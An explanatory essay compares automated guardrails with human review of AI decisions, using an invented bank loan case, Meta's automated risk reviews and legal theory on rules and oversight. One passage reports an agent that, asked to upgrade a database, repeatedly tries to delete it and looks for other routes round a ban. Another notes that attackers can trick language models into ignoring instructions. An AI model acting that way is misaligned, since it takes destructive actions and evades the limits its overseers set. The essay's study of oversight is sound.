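# Automated guardrails and human oversight of AI: what counts, and what human reviewers correct

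## How a reviewed AI decision works

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, and data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom limits significant decisions in which no person plays a real part. Partly for that reason, banks, hospitals, welfare offices and software companies have built human review into their automated processes. They have also added automated checks around their models, and some organisations count these checks as part of their oversight because people wrote the rules. People disagree about what should count as human oversight and how many mistakes human reviewers correct.

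### One loan application

In an invented example, a self-employed plumber asks a bank for a £9,000 loan to replace her van. She types in her income and debts, and the bank pulls her credit record and current account statements. A model that the bank trained on past loans then produces a risk score, which is an algorithm's estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely an outcome is for a person or case. The outcome here is default, and her score is 12%, an estimate that about twelve in a hundred borrowers like her will stop paying.

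The score settles nothing until the bank picks a threshold. Lenders call it a cut-off, and the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which a US bank regulator wrote for its examiners, describes the choice as a balance between approvals and losses. A looser cut-off brings in more revenue and more bad loans. Some banks also mark out a band of middling scores for a person to judge, and the manual's chapter on lending, the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), describes the ranges outside such a band, where the system approves or declines by itself. The plumber's bank has drawn its lines like this:

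| Estimated chance of default | System's recommendation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | Approve | The system alone |
| 6% to under 10% | Approve | A loan officer |
| 10% to under 15% | Decline | A loan officer |
| 15% or more | Decline | The system alone |

At 12%, she gets a recommendation to decline, and her file goes to an officer.

On the way it goes through several guardrails. A guardrail is an automated check around an AI system that blocks, changes or escalates some of its inputs, outputs or actions. Most of the bank's guardrails are rule-based filters, which apply conditions people wrote in advance, such as a threshold or a list of banned actions. One blocks any unsecured loan larger than half the applicant's yearly income. Another excludes applicants with a recent bankruptcy from automatic approval, however good their score. A third compares an applicant's declared income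 with the money coming into their account, and sends the file to a person if the two differ widely.

The bank also runs a learned classifier, a guardrail that is itself a trained model rather than a set of fixed conditions. It estimates whether someone has altered an uploaded payslip. Staff chose the training examples and the alarm threshold, but the model learned from the data what a forged payslip looks like. So the people who run the classifier can't work out beforehand what it will do with a given applicant, the way the author of the bankruptcy rule can. This difference matters for any claim that a guardrail reflects its makers' judgement.

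Software companies use the same two kinds of guardrails for chatbots and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists rules-based protections, such as blocklists, input length limits and pattern matching, along with classifiers that detect off-topic questions or attempts to manipulate the model.

The plumber's application triggers the income rule because she declared £38,000 but her statements show £24,000. Her score would have sent the file to an officer anyway, but if it had been 4%, only this rule would have stopped the loan from going straight through. The rule was there only because someone had thought to add it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says people often wrongly assume that automated systems will hand unusual cases to a person. Its *Human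 Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its builders gave it no way to pass the case over.

The officer opens the file, asks about the missing £14,000 and learns that the plumber's larger customers pay into a second account at another bank. The model had used only the lower figure. The officer approves the loan. This is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output or recommendation. The FDIC calls it a low-side override because the applicant gets credit despite failing the cut-off. Refusing an applicant who passed would be a high-side override. FDIC examiners also sort overrides by reason. This one is informational, since it rests on a fact that never entered the score. An intuitional override rests on the officer's own judgement, and a policy override follows a special rule that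 management has set for certain applications. The FDIC's definition therefore covers some departures produced by a rule as well as those an officer decides on. The narrower sense, in which a reviewer looks at a case and decides differently from the system, is the useful one for the argument about oversight.

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers override. The FDIC instead divides the number of overrides by the number of all applicants. If the bank receives 1,000 applications and sends 200 to officers, who override 20, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 2% by the FDIC's.

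Automation bias or rubber-stamping could easily have changed this outcome. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it failed to flag. An officer with this bias sees "decline", reads the gap in income as confirmation and never asks about a second account. She may also overlook a problem in an unflagged file because no rule covered it. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs as a formality, without examining them. The two often occur together, but their causes can differ. A biased reviewer may study a file for twenty minutes and still lean towards the machine's answer. Someone who rubber-stamps may distrust the model but approve its outputs anyway because forty files are waiting. The EDPS gives Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example of pressure to rubber-stamp. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme matched tax records against welfare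 claims and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

### Before, during and after

People can affect the plumber's application at three points. Before the system is used, a credit committee sets the cut-offs and writes the rules. While it is in use, an officer decides her case, or a manager halts the whole system. Afterwards, an auditor may look through past decisions, and the plumber may appeal.

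The usual terms for human oversight are imprecise. "Human in the loop", for example, has at least three origins, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026): the pilot who must prevent harm, the soldier who must authorise a weapon, and the person whose feedback trains a model. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a clearer test based on whether the process would produce a decision if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, and a switch if the process runs by default and the person can stop or alter it. The officer with the plumber's file is a gate, because no loan or refusal goes out until she acts. A manager who can suspend automatic approvals is a switch.

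Writing rules in advance can also count as a kind of human control. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene. A person who can adjust its sensitivity still exercises what they call anticipatory control. They require the rule-writer to have a particular deployment in mind and to be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit the choice, they call it design. By that standard, a committee exercises anticipatory control if it checks its bankruptcy rule against actual defaults every quarter, but not if it wrote the rule years ago and then dissolved. Even the committee that keeps checking acts only on the process, and doesn't see individual cases like the plumber's.

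*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that a simple preset rule, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, can count as a human decision that the machine only applies. But it also states that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, the UK legal test for whether a person really took part in a decision. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May.

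Audits and appeals both come after the decision. If an auditor samples last year's refusals and finds that the model underrates self-employed people, the bank can retrain it, which helps self-employed people who apply later. The EDPS points out that sampled decisions have already taken effect by the time anyone reviews them, and that an error in a case outside the sample may never surface. An appeal reopens one person's case, but somebody has to suspect a mistake first. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested whether consumers could spot errors in a credit decision, some from wrong data and some from flawed logic in the algorithm. *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA's February 2025 research note, reports that the way the lender explained the decision significantly affected how well people judged it, and that the effect varied with the type of error. How many errors appeals catch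 therefore depends partly on what the bank tells the people it refuses.

### Who sees which cases

During use, the bank has a choice of how much to show its staff.

Human review can require an officer to approve each case before the decision takes effect, so every wrong recommendation at least reaches someone who could change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows.

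Under live monitoring, the system's decisions take effect unless the person watching steps in. A supervisor at the bank might notice that approvals have jumped from 60% to 90% since a software update that morning, and stop the system. She can catch a fault of that size, but she is unlikely to notice a single case, such as a plumber with a second bank account. Her attention also fades during long stretches in which nothing happens.

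The plumber's bank uses exception-only review, in which officers see the middle band and whatever the filters escalate, and the system handles everything else. This differs from live monitoring, though writers often group the two, because a monitor can choose where to look, while here the cut-offs and filters determine which files an officer sees. The officer is a gate for those files, but no one reviews the rest. If a stranger's debt has been added by mistake to an applicant's credit record and has pushed his score to 16%, he gets a refusal that no officer has read, however good the officers are.

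A bank can mix these arrangements, for instance by requiring an officer's approval for every loan above £25,000 and leaving smaller ones to exception-only review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this kind of layering, with case-by-case approval for high-value decisions and those affecting vulnerable people. It also says that approving each action is inherently impossible when an AI agent acts many times during a long task. Finance appears to be moving in the same direction. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, arranges human roles along a spectrum of autonomy. The law firm TLT, in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, lists them as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The officer handling the plumber's case is an approver, while the bank's staff are at most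 observers for applicants under 6%.

### A safeguard that works and a safeguard that counts

*Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building tools, says that guardrails check automatically, while human review pauses the agent so that "a person or policy can approve or reject a sensitive action". Under that wording, a decision made by a written policy can count as human review. The wording may only be loose drafting, but whether such a decision should count is the central point in dispute.

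An arrangement can prevent wrong decisions without amounting to human oversight. If an applicant types an extra zero, the bank's income rule stops the application, and it will do the same for every such slip, at any hour and without a backlog. The rule is an excellent safeguard, but no person monitored the application or intervened in it. An automatic check can still be a bad one. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) credits automated decisions with consistency but warns that their errors can scale quickly, and a badly chosen rule would be consistently wrong about everyone it affected. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski add in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that filters tend to catch the obvious and miss what depends on context, such as plausible but inaccurate financial guidance. They work for the AI governance company Luminos.AI, so they have an interest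 in the conclusion, but keyword filters do have this limitation.

The officer can fail in the opposite way. Suppose she has training, time, the full file and authority to change any outcome, but agrees with the system on every case, including the wrong ones. The decisions are the same as they would have been without her, and published definitions disagree on whether this is oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* defines oversight by its mechanisms, in which people monitor, validate, intervene or override. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions, so hers would fail that test. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity, which technology may support, with the goal of mitigating risk. They judge its effectiveness separately, by how far it reduces harm. Baum and Laux require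 that the overseer be prepared and in a position to reduce risk substantially, so a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is a gate but not an overseer. The ICO's draft conditions cover matters such as authority, training and timing, and set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer has to correct.

Any mix of rules, classifiers and reviewers raises two questions. The first is whether a person had a real chance to change the decision, and at what point. The second is whether the mix removes more errors than it adds. That depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer or guardrail stops or changes, and on the false-override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes.

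There are three competing views on what counts as human oversight of AI. The first is that a well-made guardrail can be a form of human oversight, because rules written by people apply human judgement to every case they cover. The second is that human oversight requires a person who can change each decision. The third is that neither a guardrail nor a reviewer is enough without proof that it works.

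## The case that guardrails carry human judgement

On this view, both the loan officer and the credit committee judged the plumber's application. The committee judged part of it months earlier, when it decided that nobody should get an unsecured loan larger than half their yearly income. Its members could study past defaults, take legal advice and argue about awkward cases, while the officer has a queue of applications to get through. If the point of human oversight is to bring human judgement to automated decisions, the committee's judgement looks like the better kind, and the filter only applies it to everyone.

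Suppose the bank switches the filter off and asks its officers to enforce the same limit by hand. An officer compares the loan with the income, as the software did. If she gets the same answer, the manual check has added a two-day delay without changing the result. If she gets a different answer, she has either made a mistake or decided that the bank's policy shouldn't apply to this person, and another officer may decide otherwise. The filter doesn't make errors from fatigue, and it can log which version of the rule it applied and to what figures. An applicant or a regulator can also challenge a written rule more easily than an officer's hunch.

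Legal scholars have argued for decades about a similar choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do it in advance for a rule, while a court does it after the event for a standard. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, and the extra work is worth it when the same situation keeps coming up, as it does for a bank with thousands of similar loans. On this account, a rule is as much a human decision as a verdict, but is made earlier.

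Software can also apply a rule far more often than people could. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of code that Meta runs inside hundreds of its data systems, where it performs billions of checks a second. Some of its modules can block a request for data, for instance if the data would be used for a purpose Meta doesn't allow, and others only record what happened. Engineers simulate changes before rolling them out. They built the system partly because manual privacy audits can become outdated as the software changes. The library also covers many requests from Meta's internal AI agents, and nobody may know in advance how an agent will reach the data. The people who write a rule don't need to predict this if they have decided who may use the data and for what.

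### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Some support for this view comes from doubts about human review. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people who must repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to an emergency-room nurse who answers every alarm on her first day and, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. He calls this normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes routine.

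Amazon's alternative combines fixed guardrails against destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's privileges, and narrower permissions that a system generates for each task. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records that it acted on behalf of a named person, and whoever deployed it is held responsible for any damage. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end". Accountability gives people a reason to set up their agents carefully, but it doesn't enable anyone to stop a particular deletion.

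AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is more cautious in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a 2026 summary of its advice to NIST, the US standards agency. AWS recommends fixed controls outside the agent, because an attacker can trick a language model into ignoring an instruction but not into using access it doesn't have. It also warns that if every action needs approval, approval "becomes reflexive rather than deliberate". AWS still wants a person to make the final decision when an agent is about to start a financial transaction or change valuable production data, and it proposes saving people's attention for such cases. AWS sells the kind of controls it recommends, which is a reason to treat its advice with some care.

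Brandwine was speaking from experience and offered no measurements, though experiments on reviewers can test his claim. Even if he is entirely right, he has shown only that repeated approval is a weak safeguard. To count a filter as human oversight, the defenders also need to claim that the people who wrote the rule are, in effect, taking part in each decision. Meta has made a similar claim about its own reviews.

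### Meta's risk reviews

Meta reviews new features for risks, such as a breach of privacy or harm to children, before releasing them. Until 2025, people did almost all of this work, and a product team could not release an update until the risk assessors had approved it. On 31 May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents NPR obtained, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself then verifies that it has met them before launch.

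People would still review some projects, including those that raised new risks or where the team wanted more feedback. But manual review would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide when to ask for it. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. Its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions for users and products in the European Union.

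Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, replied in an online interview with the IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals. He objected to "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in NPR's report but confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had looked at their existing decisions and asked which parts they could "write down ahead of time", so that a system could apply them without anyone having to remember. As an example, he said a new product would be checked against data deletion rules written by people before a final human review. Anything the automated review flagged or didn't cover would go to a person.

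Sherman's reply states the encoded-judgement argument clearly, and the argument fits his example well. If Meta's lawyers have decided that the company must delete data within a set period of a user's request, a reviewer who rediscovers this for each product adds nothing. But the example is less representative of the process in the documents, because it ends in a human review, whereas most projects under the new process would get an instant decision and no manual review. Someone or something must also work out from the questionnaire which of the written rules apply, and according to the documents, that was the AI system's job.

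Meta went further in October 2025, when it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. His memo, quoted in People Matters' *Meta to replace manual reviews with automation in new restructuring move*, again reserved human judgement for new and complex issues. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts mention automation but not AI, so the jobs may have gone to ordinary software. It adds that Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039. Outsiders will therefore keep checking the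 programme as a whole, whether people or software review the individual products.

By March 2026 the company was describing AI as the core of the process. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback". He didn't say what share of the first passes the experts check, and he gave no error rate for either the old process or the new one, so his claim of better outcomes is hard to assess. (A plan that Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June is a separate matter. It concerns content review, and its 90% is a share of staff, whereas NPR's was a share of risk assessments.)

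Protti also changed the defence slightly. Sherman had said that people wrote down the decisions and a system applied them, while Protti said that people "make the rules for how we use and oversee AI". A rule about how to use an AI reviewer is one step further from the product than a rule about deleting data, and leaves the reviewer much more to decide.

### What the authors of a rule didn't foresee

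The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why written rules leave some cases undecided. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this the open texture of rules and gave two reasons for it. The people who write a rule can't know every situation that will arise. And because they haven't imagined the toy car, they haven't decided whether a quiet park matters more than the child's fun.

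Hart's park keeper knows that he has a choice to make when the toy car arrives. A program instead applies a definition of "vehicle" that somebody had to write before it would run. If that definition is anything with a motor, the program turns the child away. The bank's programmer likewise has to define "yearly income". Suppose she defines it as the total paid into the applicant's account over the past twelve months. Someone who has just returned to a well-paid job after ten months of parental leave then appears to earn very little, and the filter blocks a loan that the applicant could easily repay. The committee never discussed parental leave, and the programmer may not have thought about it either, so it is hard to name the person whose judgement the filter carries.

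Defenders can answer that the committee knew the rule would turn away some good borrowers and judged this acceptable. Frederick Schauer argued along these lines in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). Any rule will cover some cases that its purpose doesn't require and miss others that it does, and people accept this in return for decisions that are predictable and hard to bend. This is a good reply if the committee had a fair idea of how many applicants the rule would wrongly block, but if nobody ever counted them, the committee didn't weigh that harm against the benefits.

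A filter also can't detect that it is being applied to the wrong case. If the bank matches applicants to court records by name and date of birth, the bankruptcy rule may be triggered by a namesake's record. The committee did foresee bankruptcy, and the software is applying the rule exactly as written, but to the wrong person's record. An officer who phoned the applicant might learn that he had never lived in the city where the court sat. More rules, such as a check on past addresses, could catch some of these mismatches, but someone has to think of each problem first.

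Even a rule that covers the cases it was written for can fail its purpose. Brandwine described an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and keeps trying to delete it and start again. Telling the agent that it lacks permission to delete doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. A filter that bans the delete command blocks only one way of losing the data, but the people who wrote it wanted to prevent any loss. Amazon got much better results by telling the agent why the action was forbidden. That worked because the agent could use the reason, which a list of banned commands leaves out.

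Rules also go out of date. A £10,000 cap becomes stricter as prices rise, even though nobody has decided to tighten it. Meta's engineers are right that a check inside the software keeps running when the systems around it change, but someone has to keep asking whether the requirement it enforces is still the right one. Baum and Laux's condition for anticipatory control, that people can inspect the results and revise the limits, is therefore the minimum this view requires. Kaplow's comparison is also limited here, because officials and judges apply most legal rules and can object when one produces an absurd result.

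### Sending unclear cases to a person

The usual reply is that a filter can settle the clear cases and escalate the rest. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes an ambitious version of this. The company reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month against hundreds of reusable written requirements. If a new product falls outside them, as some AI features do, senior specialists decide what to do, and staff turn their decision into a new requirement. The set of rules grows as legal precedent does, with people deciding the first case of each new kind.

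This works for cases that no rule matches. A programmer can make escalation the default, so that a person reviews whatever the written conditions don't cover and nobody has to foresee the particular case. The method fails when a case matches a rule it shouldn't. The applicant back from parental leave has an income figure that is too low, but the software detects nothing unusual in her file. The filter could identify her case as unclear and escalate it only if someone had written a condition about gaps in earnings, as someone had for the plumber's mismatched figures.

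At Meta, whether a risk is recognised depends partly on what the product team writes in the questionnaire and whether it asks for a manual review. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". If a team doesn't see that its feature will appeal to twelve-year-olds, its answers will contain little that would lead the system to flag the feature. Meta's audits of automated decisions are the safeguard against this. How much they catch depends on how many projects the auditors examine and whether they look beyond the team's own answers.

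A company can escalate more cases to people, but then it runs into Brandwine's problem. At 1,800 reviews a month, the planned maximum of 90% automation would leave about 180 for people. If Meta escalated half of all reviews to be safe, people would have 900, most of them routine, and would probably start to approve them by reflex. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns against assuming that a machine's weaknesses disappear once a person joins the process. It calls this the MABA-MABA trap, after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A combined system has problems of its own, and here they arise at the handover, because a person who is excellent at unclear cases may never receive the one that matters.

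### When nobody wrote the judgement

The argument so far concerns rules that someone wrote. It is weaker for a learned classifier, such as the one that vets commands in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If the bankruptcy rule stops an application, the bank can point to the sentence responsible, and the committee can explain why it chose that sentence. When the payslip classifier flags a payslip, there is no such sentence, because nobody decided that this payslip, or payslips with these features, should count as suspicious. People judged the system as a whole, but the model classified the payslip. The ICO's draft doesn't count judging the system as meaningful human involvement.

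Defenders can say that the examples carry human judgement too. If experienced officers labelled ten thousand payslips, the classifier has learned something of how they tell a forgery from a bad scan, including things they could never have put into a rule. It may well handle Hart's unclear cases better than a fixed condition would. This is a fair case for using classifiers, but it changes the argument. People who write a rule can read it and reject a consequence they dislike before it affects anyone. The officers have to test the classifier to find out what it does, because they can't read what it learned from their labels.

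Automated reviewers can also learn the mistakes in past decisions. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's earlier approvals would learn to approve similar products, including chatbots that had held sexual conversations with children. They write for EPIC, a US privacy group that campaigns for tighter regulation, and they don't show that Meta trained its system this way. They also claim that AI can't identify new risks at all, which is too strong, because a general-purpose language model can flag a risk that no earlier review mentioned. Their narrower point holds, because any classifier that learns from past decisions tends to reproduce the threshold people actually applied, even if the company would now be embarrassed to state it.

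Many newer guardrails fall between the two kinds. A language model reads a policy that people wrote and decides whether a case breaches it. People can inspect the policy, but the model interprets it, and Hart located the difficulty in interpretation. Meta's instant decisions seem to work this way, at least in the step from a team's answers to a list of requirements. AWS expects that specialised agents might in time replace some of the fixed controls around other agents, because they could consider more of the context. Such agents might make fewer mistakes than a list of banned actions, but the people responsible for them could no longer say, as Sherman did, that they had written the decisions down in advance.

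## The case that a person must be able to change each decision

The income rule stopped the plumber's application, but no one learned of the second bank account until an officer asked about the missing £14,000. People who think every significant decision needs someone in her position argue that this person can correct errors, use discretion where a rule fits badly, listen to the applicant, and answer for the result. Writers often treat these reasons as one, although a filter can do only some of these things.

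Policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want the person to do, according to Crootof and colleagues, who list nine possible roles. Some of these roles have little to do with better decisions. A regulator might require a person to approve each high-frequency trade just to slow the market down, though a programmed delay could do that without human judgement. Fighter pilots who argue that drones can't replace them are partly protecting their jobs.

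### Errors and awkward cases

Crootof and colleagues illustrate error correction with the example of Michigan's unemployment agency. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is still a very high error rate. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' effect. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

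A filter can also correct errors if someone can describe them in advance. Michigan could have blocked every deduction until the claimant confirmed receiving the notice, which might have prevented many of the same injustices.

Discretion is harder to automate. Suppose a program estimates the risk of a treatment, assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. The estimate is sound for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows this can adjust it. The hospital could add a rule for such patients, but discretion matters most for exceptions nobody has listed. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Members of the public surveyed for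 *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) similarly wanted a person to recognise the "grey areas" in mortgage applications.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering individualisation, uncertainty and harm before applying a data-driven rule to someone. A bank can automate part of this test by escalating uncertain or high-stakes cases, as long as a competent person then judges them.

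Too much discretion is a problem, because a bank whose officers tailor every decision no longer treats similar cases alike. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a compromise in which the decision-maker follows the rule in most cases but, like the plumber's officer, may override it when errors in the data or unusual facts make it unreliable.

### Hearing the applicant and answering for the result

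Lawyers call the right to a hearing *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026) explain in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that modern law usually treats this right as owed to each party, but that its classical form also expressed the idea that a decision-maker who has heard everyone is more likely to be right. Both versions need a decision-maker who is open to persuasion but still makes up her own mind.

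A filter can ensure that people are offered a hearing, but it can't consider what they say. The bank's software could hold back every rejection until the applicant has had a chance to comment, but the income cap would produce the same result whatever she wrote. MIDAS also sent people questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Language models complicate the argument, because a model may change its answer after reading a good case for the other side. Suttle and Lillis tested how readily this happens, using 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed and arguments of varying quality for each side. Since some machines can also be persuaded, the case for requiring a person needs a further reason. One is respect. Crootof and colleagues describe a dignitary role, in which a human decision-maker shows respect for people who fear that an algorithm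 reduces them to their "data shadow". The other reason is that somebody has to answer for the decision.

Answering for a decision can mean explaining it. A judge who gives reasons for the length of a prison sentence helps the defendant decide whether to accept or contest it. But Crootof and colleagues point out that a person who explains a machine's decision needs insight into it but doesn't need the power to change it. A bank employee with no authority to override the decision could still explain the plumber's score, so the demand for explanations doesn't show that a person must have that authority.

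Answering for a decision can also mean taking responsibility for it, and this does require power. A physician who uses diagnostic software but keeps the final say is responsible for the diagnosis. The credit committee can answer for setting the limit at half of yearly income. But nobody can answer for turning down the applicant who had returned from parental leave, because nobody considered her. Amazon's logs, which link each agent to a named person, would identify someone to hold responsible, but that person wouldn't have considered her either. Having a real choice also seems to affect how overseers see their part in what happens. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

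### What an effective reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, so a filter alone can't qualify. The paper gives four conditions for that person to be effective at reducing risk. She has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help. She has self-control if she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through, and fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

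The conditions describe people, but applying them to a filter too shows what each kind of check lacks. Suppose the officer must clear forty files in a four-hour shift, which gives her six minutes for each.

| Condition | The half-income filter | The officer with six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Blocks the loan every time, but can't do anything else | Can approve or refuse, if the bank acts on her decision |
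| Epistemic access | Uses two figures, the loan and the income | Could read the whole file and phone the applicant, but rarely has time |
| Self-control | Doesn't tire, but makes no choices | Can choose, until fatigue or boredom takes her attention |
| Fitting intentions | Has none, though its authors had some | May want a fair result, or an empty queue |

Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or speaking up in a workplace that ignores the reviewer. An unattractive option still counts. If the officer must write a report each time she overrides the system, she still has causal power, although the report may put her off using it.

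Haste mainly reduces what the officer knows, and automation bias can make this worse. But speed alone doesn't rule out effective oversight. On this account, a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would have injured a colleague has made a real decision, because she knew enough and acted on it. Six minutes may be plenty for a simple file but far too little for the plumber's. Filters can help by identifying which files need a person. If they safely cleared half of the forty files, the officer would have twelve minutes for each of the rest.

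Her intentions depend partly on what else the bank asks of her. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must choose the best candidates for interview and also watch the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A loan officer with a sales target faces a similar conflict.

The first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. This connects two of the reasons for having a reviewer, because the authority, knowledge and attention that the officer needs to correct the plumber's case also make her answerable for it. A bank therefore can't make an employee responsible for a decision just by putting her name on it.

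### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, though the word "oversight" is usually used for both. In their terms, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. They class rule-based limits and programmed constraints as technical control, so the bank's income cap is control, however carefully the committee considered it.

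This kind of control can be sufficient without a person. A car's fuel injector acts too fast for anyone to supervise each pulse, and engineers can specify the situations it has to handle. Lending is different because the committee can't list every situation in which an applicant's income might look wrong. Manheim and Homewood call such omissions specification gaps and list them among the ways technical control fails.

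Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight is also awkward for people who want a reviewer in every case. Their list of control mechanisms includes a human in the loop, so an officer who approves each loan is exercising control. Their examples of oversight include appeals to a person, audits and reviews of past failures. The boundary also depends on how the system is described. Managers of a factory with an inspector at the end of an automated production line can describe her as overseeing the line or as one part of a larger system that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided the managers state how the supervision works and what it is for.

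A guardrail can still be part of oversight if it brings in a person. They classify anomaly detection as preventive oversight when it alerts someone who can intervene. By that standard, the rule that sent the plumber's file to an officer is part of oversight, while the cap that blocks a loan outright isn't. Manheim explains the practical purpose of the distinction in a post, *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, where he hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight that isn't happening.

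### If the filter were more accurate

Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse five in every hundred applicants who would have repaid, and a new automated check would wrongly refuse only two. If the officers are there only to correct errors, the bank should replace them. The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a similar argument. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he calls for better machines and would not prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are harder to fix. He accepts that people may do better at some decisions.

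Adding human review can make results worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical case in which most of the parents who appeal against exam grades are wealthy and their children deserved their low marks. If sympathetic reviewers raise those marks, the appeals add errors.

The argument for discretion is harder to settle with an average error rate, because the two wrong refusals in every hundred might all fall on people returning from parental leave, who would have done better with the officers. But this objection is still about wrong results, which a good enough system could in principle avoid.

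Greater accuracy doesn't address the other reasons. An applicant can't persuade the new check, however rarely it is wrong, and nobody has taken responsibility for her case. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human judge might be worth keeping for criminal sentences even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. How much accuracy to give up for human judgment depends on values, and the answer may differ between a prison sentence and a £9,000 loan.

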